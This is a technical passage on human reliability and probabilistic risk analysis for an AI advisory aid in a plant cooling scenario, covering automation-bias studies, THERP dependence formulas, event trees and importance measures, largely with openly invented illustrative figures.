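*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) takes this formula from research on redundant software and applies it to radiology staff who read breast X-rays with a computer aid. In an invented example of its effect, nine in ten cooling failures are easy to notice and one in ten is hard.

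| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Aid misses | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.040 |
| Operator misses | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Both miss | 0.0002 | 0.093 | 0.00948 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 0.00192, and the covariance adds 0.00756, for a total of 0.00948. The operator and the aid therefore miss the same case about five times as often as the averages suggest. The operator misses 4.8% of all cases, but 23.7% (0.00948 / 0.040) of the cases the aid missed. Hard cases make up 10% of all cases and 77.5% of the aid's misses.

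The 23.7% is the unaided baseline miss rate for the branch where the aid is silent. None of it is automation bias, because nobody in this example has relied on the aid. If operators with a silent aid missed 40% of events in a trial, reliance on the aid would account for about 16 percentage points. An analyst who subtracted the 4.8% average instead would wrongly attribute about 35 points to reliance.

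The covariance can also be negative, when the aid does well on the cases that people find hard. If the same aid still missed 4% of all cases, but only easy ones, the person and the aid would both miss 0.08% of cases, about a twelfth as many. Even an aid that missed 8% of cases, all easy, would leave fewer joint misses than the aid in the table. Strigini and colleagues hoped that such models would show when a designer should make the machine fail differently from its users, even if that makes it less effective on its own.

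A faulty sensor can have the same effect as a hard case. Suppose one flow sensor feeds both the aid and the operator's panel, and in 1% of cooling failures it sticks at a normal reading, so the aid and the operator both miss the failure. In the other 99%, the aid misses 2% and the operator 3%, independently. They then miss the same failure in 1.06% of cases, about nine times the product of their average miss rates, and the stuck sensor causes 94% of these joint misses.

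The sensor is easier to model than difficulty, because the analyst can enter "flow sensor stuck" as a basic event that defeats both the aid and the operator. Difficulty is not a component failure, so the analyst can instead split the initiating event into sudden and slow falls in flow and give each its own probabilities. The split helps only if the cases within each class are about equally hard.

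### Separating difficulty from reliance in mammography

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence for separating the two effects. The computer aid marks areas of an X-ray that may show cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of X-rays, 30 of which contained cancer. They chose the cases so that the aid had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong place. The readers found 52% of the cancers.

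The researchers could not tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they gave the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the aid. These readers found 68% of the cancers. The table shows the share of cancers each group missed, sorted by what the aid had done.

| What the aid did | Cancers | Missed by readers without the aid | Missed by readers with the aid |
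|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 54% | 79% |

Readers without the aid missed 54% of the cancers it left unmarked and only 10% of those it marked. They never saw the marks, so this 44-point gap comes entirely from differences between the cases. Readers with the aid missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, and reliance on the aid could explain at most the additional 25 points.

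The true effect may be smaller. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the aided group's miss rate was also 9 percentage points higher for cancers that the aid marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it means that the aided group was weaker, reliance on the aid would account for about 16 points of the gap. Case difficulty does not explain the gap. Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on X-ray. Without those six, readers still missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 46% without it.

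The aided readers had all used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. In this test it missed two-thirds, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The readers' trust in the tool came from the earlier trial.

Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some readers saw an abnormality and then dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. If so, an operator can take the lack of an alarm to mean that all is well, and might dismiss a slight drop in flow that they had noticed. Training operators to scan the panel would not prevent that error.

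The earlier trial covered 50 readers and 180 cases, each read with and without the aid, and found no significant effect of the aid on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and concluded that the aid helped the less discriminating readers and hindered the more discriminating ones. A plant that compared only average performance could miss a similar pattern among its operators.

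### Carrying a miss rate from a trial to the plant

The covariance formula assumes that the operator judges each case without being influenced by the aid. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers work this way and proposed a second model without that assumption. For each class of cases, it uses the aid's miss rate and two miss rates for the reader, one for when the aid succeeds and one for when it fails. Their illustrative figures are:

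| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the aid succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the aid misses | 18% | 90% |

In their example, 20% of the cases in a trial are difficult, against 10% in real screening. The reader's overall miss rate is then 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in the field. The rate used in an event tree, which is the reader's miss rate when the aid has missed the cancer, differs more. It is 61% in the trial and 46% in the field, although the aid and the readers are identical. A plant that fills its simulator exercises with difficult faults will overestimate its omission probability in the same way, unless it records the difficulty of each case and reweights the results.

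The model can also be used to judge which improvements to the aid are worth making. Cutting the aid's misses on easy cases to a tenth of their current level lowers the reader's miss rate in the field from 18.9% to 18.7%. Difficult cases are much rarer, but the same cut on them lowers the rate to 17.1%, because the reader depends on the aid's result in those cases.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a large difference between the reader's two rates does not prove that the aid influences the reader. The same difference can also arise if the class mixes cases that are easy for both the aid and the reader with cases that are hard for both. The gap between 18% and 90% could therefore be partly due to sorting the cases too crudely.

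### One operator's repeated errors

An operator who has followed one piece of wrong advice may be more likely to follow the next. In Skitka's laboratory task, students with an aid followed 65.3% of its six wrong directives on average. If every student had followed each directive with that probability, independently of the others, about 7.8% (0.653⁶) would have followed all six, but 23.1% did. The table compares the results for the 39 students with the results expected under independence.

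| Wrong directives followed | Students | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.0 |

More students than predicted are at both ends of the table, and fewer are in the middle. The counts also show that a student who followed one wrong directive had a 73% chance of following any other, compared with 51% for a student who resisted it.

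Differences between the directives cannot explain this pattern. If some directives were more convincing than others but all students were alike, the totals would vary less than independence predicts. The spread must come from differences between students or from an effect of one decision on the next. The totals cannot show which, because they don't record the order in which each student made the errors.

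Clustering does not change the probability of a single commission event, which is still 65% for a student picked at random. It matters when one accident sequence contains two decisions by the same operator. If the aid first reports that no action is needed and later advises closing the quench valve, an operator with error rates like Skitka's would accept both messages 48% of the time, against 43% under independence. The difference grows with the number of messages, and for six the probability of accepting them all is three times what it would be under independence.

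If errors are dependent because some operators are more trusting than others, giving the second decision to someone else would remove that source of dependence. If they are dependent because the aid's messages convince nearly everyone, changing the operator would achieve little.

### What a second person adds

Skitka directly tested the effect of adding a second person, using the same task with 144 students. Of these, 96 worked in 48 pairs and 48 worked alone. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. Both members were responsible for monitoring, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, representing a co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

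The experiment also varied the instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group was told to check and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

Across all crews, students averaged 1.85 omissions out of six (31%) and 3.25 commissions out of six (54%). The presence of a second person had no significant effect on either, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. Only the training made a difference, and only to commissions:

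| Training | Average commissions out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about both errors | 2.59 |

The group that learned about both types of error made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other two groups, but still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Omission errors did not fall significantly in any group. A plausible reason is that a wrong directive gives the operator something specific to check, while nothing signals the need for a check when the aid misses an event.

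A non-significant result does not prove that the second person was useless, and Skitka reports no separate averages for pairs and individuals. If members of a pair had missed events independently, and the overall average was still 31%, a person alone would have missed about 43% of events and a pair about 19%. That difference of 1.5 omissions out of six would almost certainly have been significant in a study of this size. A difference of half an omission would have gone undetected about three times in four. Full independence is therefore very unlikely, but a modest benefit from a second person remains possible.

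The shares that Skitka gives alongside the averages are unreliable, so the averages are safer to use. According to the text, 51% of participants made at least one omission and fewer than 30% made three or more. For those shares to fit the average of 1.85 omissions, the group with three or more would have to average nearly five, which is inconsistent with the reported standard deviation of 1.81.

Several features of the task could have weakened the second person's contribution. Both members watched the same screen, and the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors detecting flashes on a screen as people working alone. A companion study at NASA with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no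 one-person crews for comparison.

Even a diligent checker who never speaks to the operator can repeat the operator's mistake. Suppose half of an aid's wrong messages are convincing and people follow them 90% of the time, while the other half are unconvincing and people follow them 10% of the time. Each person then follows wrong advice 50% of the time. Two people deciding separately would both follow it 41% of the time, compared with the 25% found by multiplying their individual rates. When the first person has followed the advice, the second also follows it 82% of the time, because the message was probably a convincing one. A checker who forms a view from the panel before seeing the aid's message would probably repeat the operator's mistake less often.

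### THERP's dependence formulas

Human reliability analysts already have a standard way to adjust for dependence. THERP, the 1983 handbook method, assigns two successive tasks to one of five levels and raises the failure probability of the second task if the first has failed. If *k* is the probability that the second task fails when the two are independent, the formulas give these results:

| Level | Probability that the second task fails, given that the first failed | Value for *k* = 0.05 | Example |
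|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.05 | Routine scans of displays, well separated in time |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.098 | Shift supervisor checks an operator in a new crew |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.186 | Supervisor and operators work together in normal conditions |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.525 | Operator checks the shift supervisor |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | Skipped step on which all later steps rely |

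Hamza's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, gives a supervisor's check on an operator as an example of low dependence and an operator's check on a supervisor as an example of high dependence, because people hesitate to question a superior, especially under stress. Hamza also points out that when *k* is small, the results settle near 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, however reliable the second task would otherwise be.

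Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1 - a)\,k$$

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

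Yang and Park reversed the formula to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and a pair that never failed together would have given an estimate of zero, so the range is weak evidence of typical dependence. Yang and Park describe their results as preliminary.

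The same reversal puts the earlier examples on THERP's scale. The students' repeated commission errors correspond to a degree of dependence of about 23%, and the easy and hard cooling failures to about 20%, both between "moderate" and "high". The two people reading the same convincing or unconvincing messages have a dependence of 64%, above "high".

### Where the aid does not fit

THERP deals with one person's failure after another's, but an aid can mislead both people. Newer NRC guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), keeps the same restriction. It defines dependency as an effect of one human failure event on another and tells analysts to break longer chains into pairs. An aid's silence is not a human failure event, so it cannot be the first event in a pair.

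An analyst might work around this by treating the aid as a supervisor whom the operator checks, which suggests high dependence. This gives a tolerable first estimate of the error rates for Skitka's students. With a baseline of 3% for missed events, the formula gives 0.515, against the observed 0.41. With a baseline near zero for wrong directives, it gives 0.5, against 0.65. But this uses one dependence level for both silence and wrong advice, and it overestimates errors for silence and underestimates them for wrong advice.

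Adding a checker creates another problem, because THERP attributes all of the dependence to the task immediately before. Suppose an operator follows wrong advice to close the quench valve half the time, and a supervisor must approve the action. Without an aid, the supervisor would wrongly approve it 5% of the time. At low dependence, the formula raises this to 9.8%, and the valve closes in about 5% of cases of wrong advice. If the supervisor reads the same advice and would also follow it half the time, the right starting value is *k* = 0.5. The formula then gives 52.5%, and the valve closes in 26% of cases.

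It is therefore better to set *k* for the given aid state first, and use the dependence formula only for the added effect of one person's decision on the other's. *Report 5*, a page in Hildebrandt's notes, describes the same difficulty with SPAR-H, a simpler NRC method that borrows THERP's approach. According to the page, SPAR-H's dependency model needs an extension to combine a prior action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response.

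The formulas also only raise the probability of a second failure after a first, but an operator whom the aid has just misled may become more suspicious and do better on the next decision. THERP recognises this negative dependence, but its model deals mainly with positive dependence. Kichline and colleagues likewise give no credit for earlier successes. That caution suits a screening calculation, but it leaves out much of the benefit of an aid that is usually right.

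### Modelling the cause of the dependence

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, replace the fixed levels with a network of causes. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. If two failures share a cause *Z*, such as a confusing procedure, the first failure makes it more likely that *Z* is in a bad state:

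$$P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}) = \sum_z P(B \text{ fails} \mid Z = z)\; P(Z = z \mid A \text{ fails})$$

Cheng and colleagues write this for two human failures, but the arithmetic also works if *A* is the aid's miss and *Z* is the difficulty of the case. In the cooling example, an aid's miss raises the probability that the case is hard from 10% to 77.5%. The operator's miss rate is then 0.775 × 0.30 + 0.225 × 0.02, again 23.7%. The result matches that of the covariance formula, but here the cause is explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it.

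The method separately models cases where an earlier failure changes the conditions for a later one. An operator who has closed the quench valve is probably still looking for a leak when the standby pump needs starting. Suppose operators leave the pump off 40% of the time while searching for a leak and 2% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that they are searching in 5% of ordinary cooling failures but in 90% of those where they have just closed the valve. The probability of leaving the pump off then rises from about 4% in an ordinary failure to 36% after operators close the valve. An analyst using THERP would have to choose between 18% (moderate dependence) and 52% (high dependence).

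The paper demonstrates only the shared-cause calculation, for operators who open relief valves by hand after a nuclear plant loses all AC power. When the crew had succeeded at the earlier step, the estimated probability of failure at the later one fell, so the method can lower the estimate after a success as well as raise it after a failure. It needs a probability for every state of the shared cause and for each failure in that state. For an AI aid, the analyst would have to know how often its wrong messages are convincing and how operators respond to each kind. An average such as Skitka's 65% does not provide this information.

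## Calculating the risk under different event boundaries

After defining the states of the aid, the failure events and their conditions, an analyst can calculate how often the vessel will overheat. Repeating the calculation with different event boundaries shows how much error each alternative introduces. All figures for the cooling example are invented, and some differ from those used earlier, because round numbers simplify the arithmetic.

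In this example, the plant loses cooling flow 0.5 times a year. The aid recommends the standby pump in 95% of these demands, stays silent in 4% and wrongly advises closing the quench valve in 1%. The example leaves out states in which the aid is late, is visibly out of service or reports "no action needed".

### The numerical event tree

Operators fail to start the pump in 0.5% of demands when the aid is correct and in 10% when it is silent. When the aid advises closing the quench valve, they close it 30% of the time. If an operator does nothing, the quench stays in service and fails one time in 100. Closing the valve disables the quench, and half of the operators who close it also fail to start the pump in time, so the vessel overheats.

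| Aid state | P(state) | Operator failure | P(failure) | P(vessel overheats) | Accidents per demand | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | Does not start pump | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0000475 | 3.0% |
| Silent | 0.04 | Does not start pump | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 2.5% |
| Wrong | 0.01 | Closes quench valve | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 94.5% |

The human failures add up to 0.00475 + 0.004 + 0.003 = 0.01175 per demand. The accidents add up to 0.0015875 per demand. At 0.5 demands a year, that is 0.00079 accidents a year, or one in about 1,260 years. The commission event makes up about a quarter of the human failures and nearly all of the accidents.

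The table assumes that operators who reject the wrong advice then start the pump. If one in ten of them left it off, the accident frequency would rise by less than 0.5%.

### The general formula

The same calculation works for any number of aid states and operator responses. Let *D* be a demand, *s* an aid state and *r* a response. The accident frequency is

$$F = f_D \sum_s P(s \mid D) \sum_r P(r \mid D, s)\, P(\text{accident} \mid D, s, r) \;+\; \sum_j f_j\, P(\text{comply} \mid j)\, P(\text{accident} \mid j, \text{comply})$$

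The left-hand part covers real demands, which occur with frequency *f_D*. The right-hand part covers false advice given when nothing is wrong, where *f_j* is how often the aid gives false message *j*. The example does not yet include such advice, so its right-hand part is zero.

Textbooks often give a simpler formula. *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, an appendix hosted by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by one success or failure probability for each barrier on the path. It notes that this is valid only if the barriers are independent. They are not independent when an aid can lead the operator to disable one of them. Each probability should then be conditional on the preceding events, which the appendix says is "not always easy".

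Multiplying along each path gives the risk that each aid state carries. A demand ends in an accident with probability 0.00005 if the aid is correct, 0.001 if it is silent and 0.15 if it gives the wrong advice. With *c*, *m* and *w* as the shares of correct, silent (missed) and wrong cases, the accident probability per demand is

$$Q = 0.00005\,c + 0.001\,m + 0.15\,w$$

One wrong message therefore adds as much risk as 150 silences.

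### Merging events, multiplying layers and counting twice

Each row below changes one boundary and keeps the same invented inputs. The row with independent layers also needs a failure probability for unaided operators, set at 0.03.

| Model | Accidents per year | Compared with the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.00079 | |
| One human failure event, quench fails 1% of the time | 0.000059 | 13.5 times lower |
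| One human failure event, vessel overheats 50% of the time | 0.0029 | 3.7 times higher |
| Separate fault trees for pump and quench, multiplied | 0.000067 | 12 times lower |
| Aid and operator as independent layers | 0.0000075 | 106 times lower |
| Aid's miss rate counted twice for the omission event | 0.00077 | 2% lower |
| Aid's error rates counted twice for both events | 0.000032 | 25 times lower |

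The second and third rows merge every operator failure into one event, with the correct total of 0.01175. The mistake comes after that event, where the model can use only one probability that the vessel overheats. An analyst who thinks of the event as "operator fails to start standby pump" will use the quench's ordinary failure probability of 0.01. Analysts who merge the events would probably do this in practice, since some of the organisations that He and colleagues surveyed may include harmful actions in their error probabilities without modelling the consequences. Using 0.5 instead treats every operator who overlooked a reading as if they had also disabled the quench.

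A merged event gives the right answer if its value is the average over the three kinds of failure, 0.0015875 / 0.01175, or about 0.135. But an analyst has to build the full tree to find that average, and it applies only to this mix of failures.

The fourth row puts the two human actions in different fault trees. According to He and colleagues, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator says that analysts will normally use the event tree for actions that change the course of an accident and the fault trees for the needless switching off of systems. Closing the quench valve fits both descriptions. If the analyst adds it to the fault tree for the quench, the quench is unavailable in 0.01 + 0.003, or 1.3%, of demands. The pump stays off in 0.00475 + 0.004 + 0.0015, or 1.025%. Multiplying the two gives 0.00013 accidents per demand, which is far too low because half of the valve closures occur in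 the same demands as a pump left off. The fault trees give the right answer if both are conditional on the same aid state.

The layered model assumes that an accident requires the aid to fail, then the operator, then the quench. The aid fails in 5% of demands and unaided operators miss 3%, so the model gives 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 human failures per demand. In the full tree, the two branches where the aid fails together give 0.007. Using 0.007 would correct the operator's part, but the result would still be 23 times too low because the layered model assumes the quench is in service on every path. Its assumption that operators never fail when the aid is right matters much less.

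Wen found a similar gap in a process plant between the risk calculated by multiplying layers and the risk calculated from a network of linked causes. He warns that extra human actions may have the opposite of the intended effect, because each one is used only after the AI has failed. The same applies to the operator here, whose hardest cases are the ones the aid has already got wrong.

Counting the aid's failure rate twice changes the total by very different amounts depending on the event. Suppose the analyst enters 0.004, the share of all demands that the aid and the operator both missed, on the silent branch instead of 0.10. The omission event's probability becomes 25 times too small, but the total falls by only 2%, so a reviewer of the final figure is unlikely to notice. The same mistake on the wrong-advice branch makes the commission event's probability 100 times too small, and the total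 drops sharply.

### Comparing the aid with no aid

Without the aid, operators leave the pump off in 3% of demands, and the vessel overheats 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00015 times a year. The aid cuts human failures by 61%, from 0.03 to 0.01175 per demand, but multiplies the accident frequency by 5.3. The frequency rises because the aid replaces many failures that left the quench working with a few that disable it.

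A comparison that counts only right and wrong decisions would favour the aid. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sorts decisions by whether the person alone would have been right, whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right. An analyst can use such a classification to subtract the cases where the AI turned a right decision wrong from those where it turned a wrong decision right. In the cooling example, the net gain is 0.01825 correct decisions per demand. But the classification does not distinguish wrong decisions that disable the quench from other wrong decisions, and it has no category for cases where the AI is silent.

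The factor of 5.3 assumes that unaided operators never close the quench valve. If they close it once in 1,000 demands, the unaided accident frequency becomes 0.5 × (0.03 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5), or 0.0004 a year, and the aid then doubles the risk. Screening might easily have discarded that small probability, but it accounts for more than half of the unaided risk.

Even the factor of two favours the aid, because it assumes that operators with the aid never close the valve unless the aid advises it. If they also closed it in one in 1,000 of the other demands, the risk with the aid would be 2.6 times the unaided risk. Correct advice to start the pump might well stop an operator from looking for a leak, but there is no reason to expect the same when the aid gives no advice.

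The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. On the more favourable assumption, the two risks are equal when unaided operators close the valve with a probability of about 0.0026 per demand. The Swiss estimates for harmful actions without an aid ranged from 0.000064 to 0.012, which includes that value. To claim that its aid reduces risk, a plant therefore needs to estimate how often operators take the wrong action unprompted, which an average error rate for unaided operators does not show.

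### Adding false advice on normal days

Suppose the aid also tells operators to stop the running cooling pump twice a year when nothing is wrong. Operators comply 20% of the time, and the vessel overheats after one in 1,000 of these stops. This is the right-hand part of the general formula:

$$2 \times 0.20 \times 0.001 = 0.0004 \text{ accidents per year}$$

The total rises from 0.00079 to 0.0012 a year, and false advice causes a third of the new total. A tree that starts with "cooling flow falls" leaves out that third.

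In He and colleagues' survey, 17 organisations responded on the importance of errors of commission. Seven considered them important, and three of these specifically pointed to actions that cause initiating events. Four considered them of low importance, and the other six were unsure or had no information.

The accident rate from false advice does not depend on how often real demands occur. If cooling flow fell only once in ten years, accidents after real demands would drop to 0.00016 a year, while false advice would still add 0.0004, or 72% of the total.

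The analyst also has to check where the demand frequency came from. In this example, operators stop the pump on false advice 0.4 times a year, and flow falls for other reasons 0.5 times a year. If the plant's records since it installed the aid include both, the demand frequency is already 0.9 a year, and adding the false-advice term counts the false-advice stops twice. Treating these stops as ordinary demands would also overstate their risk, because an operator who has just stopped the pump knows what changed and can restart it.

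### Retuning the aid from silence to wrong advice

Suppose the developer now changes the aid so that it gives advice more often. It stays silent in 2% of demands instead of 4% and gives the wrong advice in 3% instead of 1%. Its overall error rate is still 5%, but the accident frequency rises to 0.0023 a year, 2.9 times the earlier figure.

A merged model would miss most of this change. Human failures rise 34%, from 0.01175 to 0.01575 per demand, and a model with a fixed probability for what follows would raise the risk by the same 34%. The merged event gave the right risk before because that probability matched the average, which has now risen from 0.135 to 0.29.

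Real AI models differ in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that such rankings reward developers for building models that guess, and proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. The rates come from test questions and are weak evidence of how either model would diagnose a cooling failure. A model that declines to answer is also more like an aid that is visibly out of service than one that is silent, because the user knows that it has not helped.

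The event tree supplies the size of the penalty for this plant. Suppose the aid would otherwise stay silent but has a possible diagnosis, which is right with probability *p*. Speaking reduces the risk only if

$$0.00005\,p + 0.15\,(1 - p) < 0.001$$

This requires *p* to be above 0.994, so on these figures the aid should announce a diagnosis only when it would be right more than 99 times in 100. If operators followed wrong advice only 5% of the time instead of 30%, the threshold would be 0.962. A developer who tunes the aid to maximise correct answers would set the threshold far lower.

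These calculations assume that the operators' behaviour stays fixed, which is the weakest part of the argument. Operators who see three times as much wrong advice may learn to distrust it. For the retuned aid to carry no more risk than the original, operators would have to follow wrong advice about 10% of the time, down from 30%. That is a large change to expect when wrong advice still appears in only three of every 100 demands.

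### Which event matters most

Analysts usually rank the events in a risk model by importance to decide which to improve or study. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines several importance measures by what the risk would be if an event were certain or impossible. Let *Q* be the accident probability, *Q*(1) its value when the event is certain and *Q*(0) its value when the event is impossible.

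- Birnbaum's measure is *Q*(1) − *Q*(0), which is how steeply the risk changes with the event's probability.
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is *Q*(1) / *Q*, the factor by which risk would rise if the event always happened.
- Risk reduction worth (RRW) is *Q* / *Q*(0), the factor by which risk would fall if it never did.
- The Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that a combination of failures containing the event has occurred, given that an accident has occurred. In the cooling example, where only one path can happen at a time, this is the event's share of accidents.

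| Event | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | Fussell–Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct, operator does not start pump | 0.0095 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 3.0% |
| Aid silent, operator does not start pump | 0.0004 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 2.5% |
| Aid advises closing quench valve, operator closes it | 0.005 | 3.2 | 18 | 94.5% |

The most important event depends on the measure used. Failure to act on correct advice ranks highest on Birnbaum's measure and RAW, because 95% of demands pass through that branch. If operators stopped acting on correct advice altogether, accidents would be seven times as frequent. The commission event ranks highest by a wide margin on RRW and Fussell–Vesely.

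RAW and RRW give different results because they have different purposes. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined both in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC. They intended RRW for choosing the improvements that would reduce risk most, and RAW for finding the features that matter most in keeping risk at its present level. The plant should therefore protect the habit of acting on correct advice, for example when it changes shift patterns or training, and spend its improvement budget on reducing wrong advice about the quench valve.

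The ranking also depends on the aid's settings. The retuning raises Birnbaum's measure for the commission event from 0.005 to 0.015, above the 0.0095 for ignoring correct advice. A ranking from last year's software version may therefore no longer hold, even though the operators and the valve have not changed.

Changing the event boundaries changes the ranking even more. In the merged model with the quench at 0.01, every accident requires a quench failure, so halving the quench's failure probability would halve the risk. In the full tree, quench equipment failures contribute to only 5.5% of accidents, so halving their probability would cut the risk by about 3%. Halving the probability that operators follow the wrong advice would cut it by 47%. A plant that relied on the merged model might spend money on more frequent quench tests without reducing how often its operators disable the quench.

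In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, described one set of thresholds then in use for nuclear equipment. An item was highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely value exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, or if either its Fussell–Vesely value exceeded 0.1 or its RAW exceeded 100. In the cooling example, the commission event and the failure to act on correct advice would meet these thresholds, but the omission event would not.

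The committee warned that a group of items can be important even when no single item in it is. Suppose the aid writes free text, and an analyst enters 200 wordings of "close the quench valve" as 200 equally likely events. Each would have a Fussell–Vesely value of 0.0047 and a RAW of 1.01, so none would pass the thresholds, although together they cause 94.5% of the accidents. Splitting events too finely can therefore hide a risk as effectively as merging them.

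The committee also noted that incomplete modelling of human performance distorts the measures. For example, adding the false advice on normal days leaves the commission event's contribution at 0.00075 accidents a year, but the event's share falls from 94.5% to 63% because the total is larger. Where possible, the committee preferred to judge a decision by its effect on the accident frequency itself. With a tree this small, an analyst can recalculate the frequency for each proposed change.

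### Testing the least certain inputs

Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then looking for better data on the events where it is high. By that approach, refining the estimate for the omission event is a poor use of effort, because accidents would rise by only 23% even if operators missed every demand on which the aid was silent. Measuring an omission rate would take about 1,700 simulated demands, as estimated earlier, and at this plant would improve the figure for only 2.5% of the risk.

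Birnbaum's measure does not account for how uncertain an estimate is, however. It is highest for failure to act on correct advice, but the aid gives correct advice in most demands, so the plant can measure this probability fairly easily. If the true probability were 0.02 instead of 0.005, the risk would rise by 9%. The probability of following wrong advice has about half the Birnbaum value but could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to well above one half.

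An older study of the Oconee-3 nuclear plant in South Carolina shows how much a range that wide can matter. In *A Risk Methodology to Evaluate Sensitivity of Plant Risk to Human Errors*, Samanta, Wong and colleagues set lower and upper bounds for each human error probability by dividing and multiplying it by 21 for omissions during operation and by 24 for commissions, capping the results at 1. Moving all the human error probabilities together from their lower to their upper bounds raised the estimated frequency of a core melt from 0.0000023 to 0.031 a year, a factor of more than 10,000.

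Applying the factor of 24 to the cooling example's commission probability gives a range from 0.0125 to 1. The table compares the resulting accident frequencies with the two unaided baselines and leaves out false advice on normal days.

| P(operator closes valve, given wrong advice) | Accidents per year | Relative to unaided, valve never closed | Relative to unaided, valve closed once in 1,000 demands |
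|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.000075 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.00017 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.00029 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.00079 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.0017 | 11 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 17 | 6.4 |

The aid reduces risk only if operators follow the wrong advice less than about 4% of the time, or less than about 14% if unaided operators sometimes close the valve. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong directives 65% of the time. Control-room operators may do much better, but the plant would need evidence of a very large improvement before claiming that the aid makes it safer. That evidence would have to come from tests of wrong advice about the quench valve, since compliance varies with how convincing the message is.

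The rate of wrong advice is about as uncertain. If engineers estimated the 1% from three wrong messages in 300 simulated cooling failures, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 2.9%, and the accident frequency would range from 0.00019 to 0.0022 a year. Because the tree multiplies the rate of wrong advice by the operator's probability of following it, a 10% error in either has the same effect on the result. Engineers can estimate the aid's rate more precisely by running more simulations, which is cheaper than recruiting more operators.

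Wen treated uncertainty in a similar way, running his network once with every probability at its lower limit and once with every probability at its upper limit. The probability of staying in the safe state fell only from 97.0% to 96.3%, while the probability of an accident rose 14-fold. Such a difference would be hard to detect from a plant's ordinary operating record.

Samanta and colleagues also found that raising all the human error probabilities fivefold multiplied the core melt frequency by 33. They attributed this to accident paths with several human errors, where the increases multiply together. In the cooling tree, the 0.5 on the commission path partly represents a second human error, the failure to start the pump after closing the valve. If an understaffed shift tripled every human error probability, with a cap at 1, accidents would be 5.8 times as frequent.

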